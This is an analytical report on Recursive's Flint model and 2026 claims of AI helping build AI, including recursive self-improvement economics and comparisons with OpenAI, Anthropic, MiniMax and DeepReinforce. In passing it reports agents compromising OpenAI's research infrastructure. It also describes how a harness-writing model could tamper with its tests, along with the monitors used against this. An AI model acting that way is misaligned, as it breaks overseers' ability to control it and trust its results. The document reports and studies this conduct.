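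Many of the documented discoveries would also do little to help the machine. A kernel for an Apple laptop doesn't help experiments on rented data-centre chips. The compression recipe might help a little, by making some of the models inside the system cheaper to run. New optimizers and better training infrastructure would help more, because they could speed up every later experiment, but Recursive gives no examples of its discoveries in those areas. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even improving one component might not make the whole system a better researcher. If the machine spends most of its time on bad ideas, faster training lets it reject them sooner but doesn't improve the next idea.

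Recursive could settle the question with an experiment. It could give copies of the Eureka Machine from before and after the Flint project the same chips, budget and set of new research tasks. If the later copy found larger improvements over several runs, that would show that building Flint had made the machine better. Testing a third copy with Flint installed would show whether the model itself helped.

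Both versions of the machine would need to use the same outside models. If Recursive rented a stronger model from another company between the two versions, the later one would probably do better for that reason alone. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about robots, saying that researchers can attribute a later difference to the improvement process only if the systems began with equal capabilities. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving agents, adds that a more capable agent is not necessarily better at producing further improvements. So a higher coding score wouldn't be enough, and the comparison would have to measure the research the machine does.

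### The five-level scale of self-improvement

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by Duan and colleagues, gives another way to classify Flint. It sorts AI systems into five levels by their ability to improve themselves. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reported on the scale on 30 October.

At the bottom of the scale, AI carries out improvements while people largely lead development. Higher up, systems become better at finding their own weaknesses and need less direction. At the top, according to the summary in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), an AI improves the improvement process itself. Only this top level clearly matches the strict meaning of RSI.

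*Compile Once, Run Cheap* describes a system that builds reusable skills for robots while the underlying AI model stays fixed. The paper places this system at the first three levels and doesn't claim the fifth. Flint probably belongs somewhere in the first three levels too, since the Eureka Machine improved an external product and Recursive reports no change to the models inside the machine.

Flint's place on the scale depends on who had the ideas. It belongs near the bottom if, for example, an engineer suggested compressing the output layer, and higher if that idea came from the machine, as Recursive's wording suggests. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* distinguishes a system's autonomy from the strength of the evidence for it. Flint might reach the third level based on the company's description, but outsiders could confidently give it only the first.

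### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Even a closed loop accelerates only if each round speeds up the next by more than rising difficulty slows it down. Work that AI can't do also limits how much faster a round can go.

Suppose a team takes 100 days to build a model, and AI can do 90 days' worth of that work ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 9, but the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 19 days, making it about 5.3 times faster overall. If the AI becomes ten times faster again, its part takes less than a day and the project takes 10.9 days. The second tenfold improvement makes the project only 1.7 times faster. However fast the AI gets, the project can't take less than 10 days unless AI takes over some of the remaining work.

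Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the same pattern for the efficiency of AI software. If AI improves some of the algorithms that go into a model and people have to improve the rest, progress may speed up for a while and then stall. They call this a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because an algorithm nears its natural limit. Their example is a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast.

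Flint has a limit of this kind. On an M4 Pro, it runs at about 60% of the speed that the simple memory calculation allows. Unless the model or the way it generates text changes, perfect kernels would make it at most 1.7 times as fast. Even if the Eureka Machine were superhuman at writing kernels, it could soon run out of useful work on them.

The length of each round matters too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes a delay between a gain in AI capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. Flint took almost four months to build. If each new model made research 10% more productive, three four-month rounds would raise productivity by a third in a year, while twelve one-month rounds would more than triple it.

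### What full automation would do to the pace

If AI did all the research, human work would no longer limit the pace. Progress could still slow down, because new improvements usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether it does depends on whether the difficulty of the research grows faster than the ability of the AI doing it.

Economists can express this with one number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software counts as having doubled when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability.

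The effect on the pace follows in three steps. To double the software once, the total effort has to double 1/r times, which means growing by a factor of 2^(1/r). Every software doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the researchers are now software as well, so after each doubling the same chips can do twice as much research per month. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives

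next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The first doubling in the table takes 12 months.

| r | Time for each of the first five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 | Almost 10 years |
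| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | Under 3 years |

With an r of 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 41 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall at some point, but a great deal could change before it did.

### Current estimates of r

Cunningham and colleagues show how to estimate r from past growth by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which includes both people and computing power. In the estimates they collect, staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown twofold to threefold a year, and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. Salaries made up roughly a third of the cost of developing models, so staff growth gets a weight of one third and chip growth two thirds. With these weights, research effort triples each year.

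The growth of software efficiency is harder to determine. The table compares each of the paper's estimates with this tripling of effort. The ratio of the logarithms of the two yearly factors gives r, because r compares numbers of doublings.

| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 |
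| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All of model development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All of model development | 2.1 |

These values are rough because the chip figure counts all chips, including those that serve customers, and because Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing laboratories use to run AI models as researchers. The range still includes 1, so the evidence can't establish whether full automation would speed progress up or let it slow down. If the last doubling took 12 months, the next would take more than three years at the lowest estimate and a little over eight months at the highest.

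Cunningham and colleagues use a different test for the present, when AI does only part of the research. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is about 9%. By that estimate, AI is speeding up AI research, but not enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They think the effect has been getting stronger.

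### Is computing power a limit?

The calculation with r assumes that research effort doubles whenever the software does. That may be too optimistic, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

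A small change in this assumption can turn a speedup into a slowdown. Suppose r is 1.1 and the software has just doubled in 12 months. If research effort also doubled, the next doubling takes about 11 months. If effort rose by only 41%, because there aren't enough chips for the extra experiments, it takes about 16 months.

Better researchers might avoid the problem by choosing their experiments more carefully. Economists ask whether thinking and computing are substitutes, where more of one can make up for less of the other, or complements, where a shortage of either holds back the work. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer this with ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but two versions of their model gave conflicting results.

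This uncertainty was also the main disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted on 27 November 2026. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10–20%. In this scenario, AI uses a fixed pool of chips so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil argues that there is too little evidence for such a long-lasting loop. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not, and that a large acceleration would probably follow.

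Evidence from inside laboratories gives some support to Kokotajlo. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns so far. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't examine the reasons for that conclusion. A limit might also appear only after AI does more of the work. In a July note for METR (2026), two co-authors of the economics paper write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

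### Is research judgement a limit?

Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth studying and recognise good answers that no program can score. If AI remains poor at this, the speed of research will still depend on people.

According to METR's latest measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the length of task with checkable answers that models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means how long a skilled person needs. The results for judgement are weaker. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

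In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI can make rapid progress without good research judgement. The philosopher Toby Ord has observed that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions in mathematics. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the subject, without that ability. He thinks enough persistence and knowledge of other people's work can replace much of a researcher's taste. He expects these strengths to matter even more in AI research, where a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new recipe works and can do without a theory of why.

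The reply works best when researchers already have a good measure of success. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the critic Cindy Wu objects that defining such a measure is most of the work. An AI can easily raise a badly chosen score without becoming more useful. Patel answers that good measures already exist, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. He also argues that AI could automate much of the work on data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can develop without being experts in other fields.

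Wu's objection fits Flint better than Patel's answer. Flint did well on the coding tests that Recursive chose, but still needed an update to fix its tool calls. Patel's finding about data also makes Recursive's silence about Flint's data more important. If data drives most of the progress, a detailed account of how the Eureka Machine chose Flint's training data would be better evidence of a powerful self-improvement loop than another fast kernel.

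### Measuring the loop with a second model

Flint provides some information about which parts of model development AI can speed up. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when making a model run faster, and less in designing architectures. Recursive's examples fit the first part of that prediction, and its architecture search suggests that AI can help with the harder task too. But the company doesn't report how much time AI saved on either task, so its examples can't be used to estimate the numbers in the 100-day calculation.

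Flint alone also cannot provide an estimate of r, which depends on how progress changes as effort accumulates, but a comparison with a second model could. If Recursive doubled its total research effort and then built a model that matched Flint with a quarter of the training compute, it would have gained two software doublings from one doubling of effort, so r would be 2. If the new model needed 62% as much compute as Flint, r would be about 0.7. To make this calculation possible, Recursive would have to publish the training compute and research effort for both models, and its Flint announcement contains neither figure.

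One company's result could also be misleading. Recursive can adopt methods that other laboratories publish and rent better models from them, which would raise its apparent r even if the Eureka Machine had not improved. To separate those effects, Recursive would need to compare the old and new versions of the machine using the same outside models and published research.

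## How does Flint compare with other 2026 reports of AI building AI?

OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and DeepReinforce all reported in 2026 that AI helped build their models. In each case the AI worked on its own training or on later models in the same family, but Recursive doesn't report this for Flint. OpenAI, Anthropic and MiniMax also gave figures for how much AI did, though these measure very different things. Recursive gave no such figures, but it described the engineering more specifically than the others. None of the five companies has published a measured speed-up for building a whole model.

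### Early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), calls it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself".

A model can help with its own training because developers save copies of it during training. An early copy may already code well enough to read the logs of the ongoing run and find, say, a faulty setting that keeps crashing the run. Engineers then correct the setting, which benefits the finished model.

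OpenAI's examples are mostly of this kind. Its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, and to build tools that showed how the new model's behaviour differed from earlier models'. Engineers used it to adapt the harness, the software around the model, and to track down bugs that affected users. After the launch, the model adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell. During testing, one researcher asked how much more work the model did per turn. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions and positive or negative replies, ran them over all the session logs and wrote up the result.

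The work OpenAI describes covers training, testing, the harness and deployment. OpenAI doesn't mention the model choosing data, designing the architecture or compressing anything. The work is therefore narrower than what Recursive claims for Flint and hardly overlaps with the three jobs Recursive describes in detail.

OpenAI gives no figure for AI's share of the work or for the speed-up, saying only that the tools brought "powerful acceleration". In most of the examples, a staff member had a question and used the model to answer it. The announcement's claim that the model is 25% faster refers to how quickly it runs for users, which OpenAI credits to infrastructure improvements.

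GPT-5.3-Codex has a stronger claim than Flint to being a closed loop, because early versions helped improve later ones. But the loop was short, and people ran it. Some of the help may also have come from a predecessor, since OpenAI uses the name Codex for its agent product too, and that product ran on older models before this one. Futurism's *Creation Myth* asked whether the announcement was the long-awaited sign of recursive self-improvement and answered "Not quite", noting that OpenAI's more sober wording describes a model that accelerated its own development.

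The finished model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, at some of the skills it would need to help build the next model. It scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 64.0%, but gained only 0.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the model's own help contributed to either gain.

### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives figures covering the company's whole research organisation. Fortune (2026) called the picture "unusually granular". OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

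By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The ratio compares the agents' running time with people's working time, counting eight hours as a day. For example, a researcher who works eight hours while four agents each run for a little over six produces a ratio of about 3.1.

By that measure agents account for about three quarters of all the hours, but this isn't their share of the work. An agent might take much more or much less time than a person on the same task, and some of its results may be useless.

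Spending on agents and the number of tokens they produce are also imperfect measures of the work they do. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, called the spending chart the best illustration of how far coding agents took off at OpenAI during the year. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese article by 龙, reports that the number of tokens produced by the median research employee's agents had grown 124-fold since December 2025. Agents produce tokens when they reason, retry and make mistakes, so the work done could have grown far less.

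OpenAI assessed coverage by sorting its agents' output into the six phases of AI research defined by Epoch AI, a research institute: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every phase between January and August. Research and infrastructure code grew the most, by 198,200 tokens per researcher per day, according to 龙. Technical help and review grew by 158,800, and launching, monitoring and debugging runs by 133,100. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. Planning takes few words, so a token count would understate an agent's influence over it, but OpenAI also states that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

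Agents needed a good deal of supervision on longer tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI thinks agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and fewer researchers were asking for help in a main technical support channel. But OpenAI's supply of chips also grew, which would allow more experiments with or without agents. The company also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures.

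Automation also delayed some of OpenAI's work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.) In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Astra's share of computing for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving other work onto the chips. A calculation of the time agents save should subtract such delays.

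### What Anthropic's 80% and 52-fold figures measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains the two numbers people are most likely to compare with Flint. It came out on 4 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure counts lines of code that reached production. Anthropic's leaders have also said 90% or more, which includes throwaway scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is more conservative because the company can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

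The codebase presumably includes Anthropic's products as well as the code for training models, so this figure isn't the share of Claude that Claude built. A line of code is also weak evidence of who decided what the program should do. Anthropic says an engineer typically directs and reviews the work.

AI's share of the code can rise a long way just because the total grows, even if people write as much as before. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Someone who used to merge 100 lines a day would now merge 800. If that engineer still wrote 100 by hand, Claude would have written 700, or 87.5%. In practice, some staff have stopped writing code altogether, and one told Anthropic they hadn't written any for about five months. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

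The 52-fold figure comes from a test that Anthropic runs on every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which a fixed set of checks confirms. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

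Anthropic warns readers not to treat this as a real-world training speed-up, because the size of the multiple depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, contestants had already made training 34 times as fast before Recursive cut the time by another 2.8%. Anyone who started from the original code could report a multiple in the thirties by copying what was already public, and the last 2.8% may have been harder to achieve than many of the earlier gains. Anthropic's test is more useful for comparing Claude models with each other, since they all start from the same code.

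Anthropic came closer to measuring a speed-up in actual work when it polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI, on the same kinds of projects. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. Evaluating Flint also requires a more demanding comparison than one with no AI, because Recursive's staff would have had ordinary coding agents even without the Eureka Machine.

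The report is more informative about research decisions, about which Recursive discloses very little. Anthropic selected 129 moments because a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. In 127 other cases where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. So Claude could often improve on a bad decision, but replacing all of people's decisions with Claude's would probably have made the research worse.

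In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Results were measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and $18,000 of computing. Their running time was roughly ten times the hours two people work in a week, so the comparison shows what agents can do with plenty of time more than how efficient they are. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

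The figures show AI working on coding, experiments and code review, while people choose most of the goals. A self-improvement loop is plausible because Anthropic's staff use each Claude to help make the next. Human code review is a bottleneck because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, and a retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

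### A model that works on its own harness

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, released its M2.7 model on 18 March 2026. Its release post calls M2.7 "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution" and says the model can handle 30% to 50% of the reinforcement learning team's workflow. CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) likewise applies the figure to certain research and development scenarios, so it doesn't measure how much of M2.7 the model built itself.

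In the workflow MiniMax describes, a researcher discusses an idea with the agent. The agent looks up earlier work, prepares the data, and launches and monitors the experiment. It then reads the logs, fixes bugs and analyses the results, and the researcher joins in for critical decisions. MiniMax doesn't explain whether the percentage counts steps, hours or something else. If it counts hours, and the agent's part takes no time, the team would finish between 1.4 and 2 times as fast.

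MiniMax also had an early version of M2.7 build the harness that its research agents use. The model updated its own memory and wrote dozens of "skills" (reusable instructions for particular jobs) to help with reinforcement learning experiments, then improved the harness based on the results. This is closer to a closed loop than anything Recursive describes for Flint, because the model changed part of the system that was training it. MiniMax reports no comparison of the old and new harnesses on later research, which would be needed to show that the loop had sped anything up.

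It does report a smaller experiment, in which M2.7 ran unattended for more than 100 rounds to make a model better at programming without changing the model's parameters. In each round, M2.7 studied failed attempts, planned a change, edited the harness, ran the tests and kept or reversed the change. It found better settings for how the model picks its next token, wrote more specific working instructions and added a check for agents stuck repeating themselves.

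MiniMax reports a 30% gain on its internal tests but doesn't say whether that means 30 percent or 30 percentage points, so a starting score of 50 could have become 65 or 80. MiniMax also doesn't say in its post whether M2.7 chose its changes using the same tests that produced the final score. If it did, some of the gain could be luck.

Outsiders can check other claims more easily because MiniMax has put M2.7's weights on Hugging Face. For example, they can try to repeat its test on 22 machine learning competitions from MLE Bench Lite, a benchmark that OpenAI published. M2.7 had 24 hours in each of three trials and won medals in 66.6% of the competitions on average, level with Gemini 3.1 and behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 75.7%.

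Each of those competitions can run on a single Nvidia A30, a modest data-centre chip. People outside the industry can now afford to try small versions of AI building AI, as the journalist Will Knight reportedly did for Wired in July 2026.

### Ornith's self-made training material

DeepReinforce released Ornith-1.0 in June 2026 and describes it as a self-improving family of coding models. The models range from 9 billion to 397 billion parameters, according to ornith-ai's *Ornith-1.0-35B*, the developer's page for one of them. They build on Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, so those companies had already chosen the architecture and done the pretraining. Willison notes that both models' licences appear to allow building on them.

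Ornith-1.0's self-improvement happens during reinforcement learning. Ordinarily, people write the harness and the model only practises solving tasks inside it. Ornith-1.0 writes a harness for the task as well as solving it. To fix a bug in a calendar program, for example, it might write a procedure that reproduces the bug first and reruns the tests after every edit, then follow it. If the fix passes, training makes both the procedure and the solution more likely in future.

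A model that writes its own harness can cheat by writing one that interferes with the tests. Open Source For You's *DeepReinforce Open Sources Ornith-1.0 Coding Models* describes three defences. The model can't change the environment in which its code runs, a monitor looks for attempts to alter the checks or open protected files, and a separate AI judge can overrule a passing score. DeepReinforce keeps the judge frozen, so it doesn't learn along with the model. These safeguards also limit how recursive the process can be, because the model improves its own training material but is held to a fixed standard of success set by people.

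The successor, Ornith-1.5, also invents new training tasks, according to the Ornith Team's *Ornith-1* (2026), the guide that accompanies the models. *Ornith 1.5 397B*, the page for the largest version, contrasts this with relying on a fixed set of tasks chosen by people.

Ornith is the only one of these projects with published scores for two successive rounds. The largest version is the same size as Qwen3.5-397B, which was almost certainly its starting point, so the scores give a rough idea of whether the gains grew or shrank.

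| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Ornith-1.0-397B | Ornith-1.5-397B | Gain in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 53.5 | 77.5 | 86.1 | 24.0, then 8.6 |
| NL2Repo | 36.8 | 48.2 | 59.5 | 11.4, then 11.3 |
| DeepSWE | 1 | 8 | 56 | 7, then 48 |

Improvement slowed on the first test, held steady on the second and sped up enormously on the third. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this. A model that already solves most of Terminal-Bench has few points left to gain, while DeepSWE seems to be so hard that scores stay near zero until a model passes some threshold. DeepReinforce also did other kinds of training, and the guide doesn't report how much time or computing each round took. The figures are therefore not evidence of acceleration, and choosing the right benchmark could easily make a loop appear to accelerate.

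Ornith also casts doubt on Recursive's claim that Flint leads mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters in agentic coding. Ornith-1.0-35B, which belongs to that category, came out four months before Flint. DeepReinforce reports that it scored 64.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against Flint's 54.9%, and 75.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, against 74.2%. Each company ran its own tests. Both used the agent program Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench, but in slightly different forms, and DeepReinforce made some modifications. They used different agent programs on SWE-Bench Verified, where the 1.4-point gap is too small to be meaningful. The gap of more than nine points on Terminal-Bench is harder to attribute to differences in testing. Flint may well be the faster model, since it activates fewer parameters and has custom kernels.

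### Why the figures can't be ranked

The figures in these reports measure different things, so they can't be ranked on one scale. Anthropic's 80% is a share of lines of code across a company, MiniMax's 30% to 50% is a share of one team's workflow, and OpenAI's 3.1 compares running time with working time. The 52-fold figure is the speed of one program, and Recursive's "nearly every part" refers only to stages.

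A laboratory can truthfully report impressive figures for AI's contribution even when its work has sped up only modestly. Suppose it spends 200 days on a model, with 60 days of writing code, 100 of waiting for experiments and training runs, and 40 of deciding what to try and judging the results. AI then does 80% of the coding instantly, which cuts the 60 days to 12. It also makes one training script 52 times as fast, but that script accounted for only 4 of the 100 days of waiting. The project now takes about 148 days, so the laboratory is working about 1.35 times as fast.

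A second laboratory might report only that AI had made its main training program three times as fast. If that program used to take 80 of the 100 days of waiting, the speedup would save 53 days, slightly more than the first laboratory's two improvements combined.

OpenAI published a second set of measurements on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and divided them into inputs, process and outputs. This division is useful for the other reports too. Agent hours and spending are inputs, which a company can increase by running more agents. Lines of code and numbers of experiments are only intermediate outputs, since an experiment can fail and code can be unnecessary. The final output a laboratory wants is a better model, sooner or for less money. Flint is a final output with almost no published inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic have published many inputs and intermediate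 outputs, but have not connected them to a particular model.

### Flint beside the other reports

The table sets out what each developer has reported. The companies supplied all the figures themselves.

| Developer and model | Stages AI touched | Figure given | Did the model work on itself or a successor? | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Training, testing, harness, deployment | None for share or speed-up | Yes, early versions helped with later ones | The finished model, through paid access |
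| OpenAI, research organisation | All six phases of research, with very little planning | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Agents help to develop OpenAI's later models | Published charts and a short account of the methods |
| Anthropic, Claude | Coding, code review, running and designing experiments | Over 80% of merged lines; about 52-fold on one training script | Staff use each Claude to help build later ones | Finished models, through paid access; summary figures |
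| MiniMax, M2.7 | Reinforcement learning experiments, data preparation, harness | 30% to 50% of one team's workflow | Yes, an early version built and improved research tools | Weights |
| DeepReinforce, Ornith-1.0 | Post-training | Benchmark scores only | Yes, it wrote harnesses for its own training | Weights, under an MIT licence |
| Recursive, Flint | Nearly all, with details for architecture, compression and kernels | None for share or speed-up | No sign of it so far | Weights, under an Apache licence; the software that runs it |

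Flint's weights are public, which is a clear advantage over the OpenAI and Anthropic reports. Anyone can download the model, time it and confirm that the output layer is stored at 4 bits. Recursive has also released rec, the program it optimised to run Flint on recent Apple chips, so programmers can study the engineering directly. MiniMax and DeepReinforce publish weights too, but much of what they credit to AI happened in a harness or a training process, and inspecting the weights reveals little about either.

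Building from scratch also makes Flint a better test of how many stages of model development an AI system can contribute to. Recursive had to go through every stage, so its system had the chance to contribute to each one, whereas DeepReinforce could skip choosing an architecture and most of the training. Ornith's scores suggest that building from scratch doesn't necessarily produce a better model.

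Recursive's greatest strength here is that it names specific changes, such as the new parameter counts and the distillation stage in the compression recipe, so another team could test whether they help. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic can test the 80% figure.

The missing figures are still a serious weakness, because without them almost any division of labour between people and AI remains possible for Flint. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are imperfect, but unless the companies are misreporting their own records, an outsider can be fairly sure that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and that OpenAI's agents do little of the planning.

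Flint is also a small model, and the results of automated research don't always hold at a different scale. Anthropic found this when its agents' safety result didn't carry over cleanly to production models. OpenAI and Anthropic use AI in developing some of the largest models, where a bad decision can waste far more computing than Flint's whole training run used. They also use their existing models to help build new ones, so an improved model can contribute to later research. Recursive hasn't reported using Flint this way.

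Recursive could close part of the gap without running new experiments. An automated system that builds on its earlier results must keep some record of them. The company could probably use that record to count how many experiments the Eureka Machine ran at each stage of Flint, how many of its proposals reached the final model, and how often a person stepped in.

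## What did researchers and commentators conclude from Flint?

Researchers outside Recursive seem to have published very little about what Flint means. Most of the named people who wrote about it in the first weeks were journalists, who mainly covered it as a fast new coding tool from a well-funded startup. The fullest interpretation came from Socher, who has an obvious interest in how people see Flint. No prominent researcher or safety writer appears to have argued that Flint is overhyped or that it is a warning, though either argument would be easy to make from the evidence.

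### Who wrote about Flint

At The Next Web, Constantin presented Flint as Recursive's first step towards its goal, and noted that some researchers fear self-improving AI could escape human control, though that fear is about the general idea rather than Flint itself. Smith was more interested in what happens when programmers install Flint, and thought it raised questions about code quality, how companies should govern AI agents and how they should keep testing the models they use. These questions would arise even if people had written all of Flint's code by hand.

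Independent testers have also contributed little so far. The best-known outside measurement is Nvidia's figure for the custom kernels, and Nvidia is an investor.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long weekly newsletter about AI and its risks, so one might expect it to discuss Flint. The opening summary of Mowshowitz's *AI #192* (2026), published eight days after Flint's release, covers Anthropic's plan to sell shares, a new Google model and a series of hacks, but not Flint. Such summaries include only the biggest stories, so the omission suggests that Flint wasn't one of them. It doesn't suggest that Mowshowitz had examined Recursive's claim and dismissed it.

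The limited response to Flint is understandable. It is far from the strongest model available, and Recursive's account of the automation is only a few paragraphs long, which gives researchers little information for reviewing the Eureka Machine.

### Recursive's view that Flint is a first step

Recursive calls the project a practical test of the Eureka Machine and calls Flint its starting point. The argument behind those phrases goes roughly as follows:

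- Making an AI model consists of research and engineering jobs.
- The Eureka Machine helped with nearly all of those jobs, and the result was a competitive model.
- A system that can help to make one model can help to make later ones, including models that will run inside it.
- So Flint is a first working step towards AI that improves itself.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the second is plausible if "helped" can mean a small contribution. The conclusion depends on the third, which Flint doesn't test. If a workshop uses a new lathe to build a good bicycle, that shows the lathe works, but not whether the workshop can build a better lathe.

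Recursive's documented results also fall far short of its stated ambition. In May, Brandom described the company's aim as a model that can find its own weaknesses and redesign itself to fix them without human involvement. The December update to Flint would be a useful test of that description because the original model had a clear weakness, its faulty tool calls. If the Eureka Machine noticed the fault without prompting from staff and then designed the new post-training, the update would support Recursive's view better than the original release does, but if engineers fixed the fault after customers complained, the update would be ordinary software maintenance.

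The best defence of Recursive's view is that a system can take a first step towards building its own successor by helping to build an ordinary model. A system that couldn't do this would have no chance of building its successor. Failure would therefore have counted against the company's plan, so success has to count at least slightly in its favour.

Flint's strength as evidence depends on how likely Recursive was to succeed anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the Eureka Machine is a capable research system. They expect Recursive to produce a competitive small model 90% of the time if it is, and 70% of the time if it isn't, because the staff are skilled and have plenty of money. Flint should then raise their confidence from 50% to about 56%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks the team could have succeeded without the machine should make a similarly small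 adjustment. The kernels and the compression recipe are stronger evidence than the finished model, since Recursive attributes them specifically to the machine.

### The view that Flint is ordinary optimisation

A sceptic could accept everything Recursive has documented and object only to the term "self-improvement". Engineers have long used software to search for better designs when a program can score the results, and Recursive hasn't reported that the gains made the Eureka Machine a better researcher. On this view, Flint is good automated engineering, and self-improvement is something the company hopes to achieve later.

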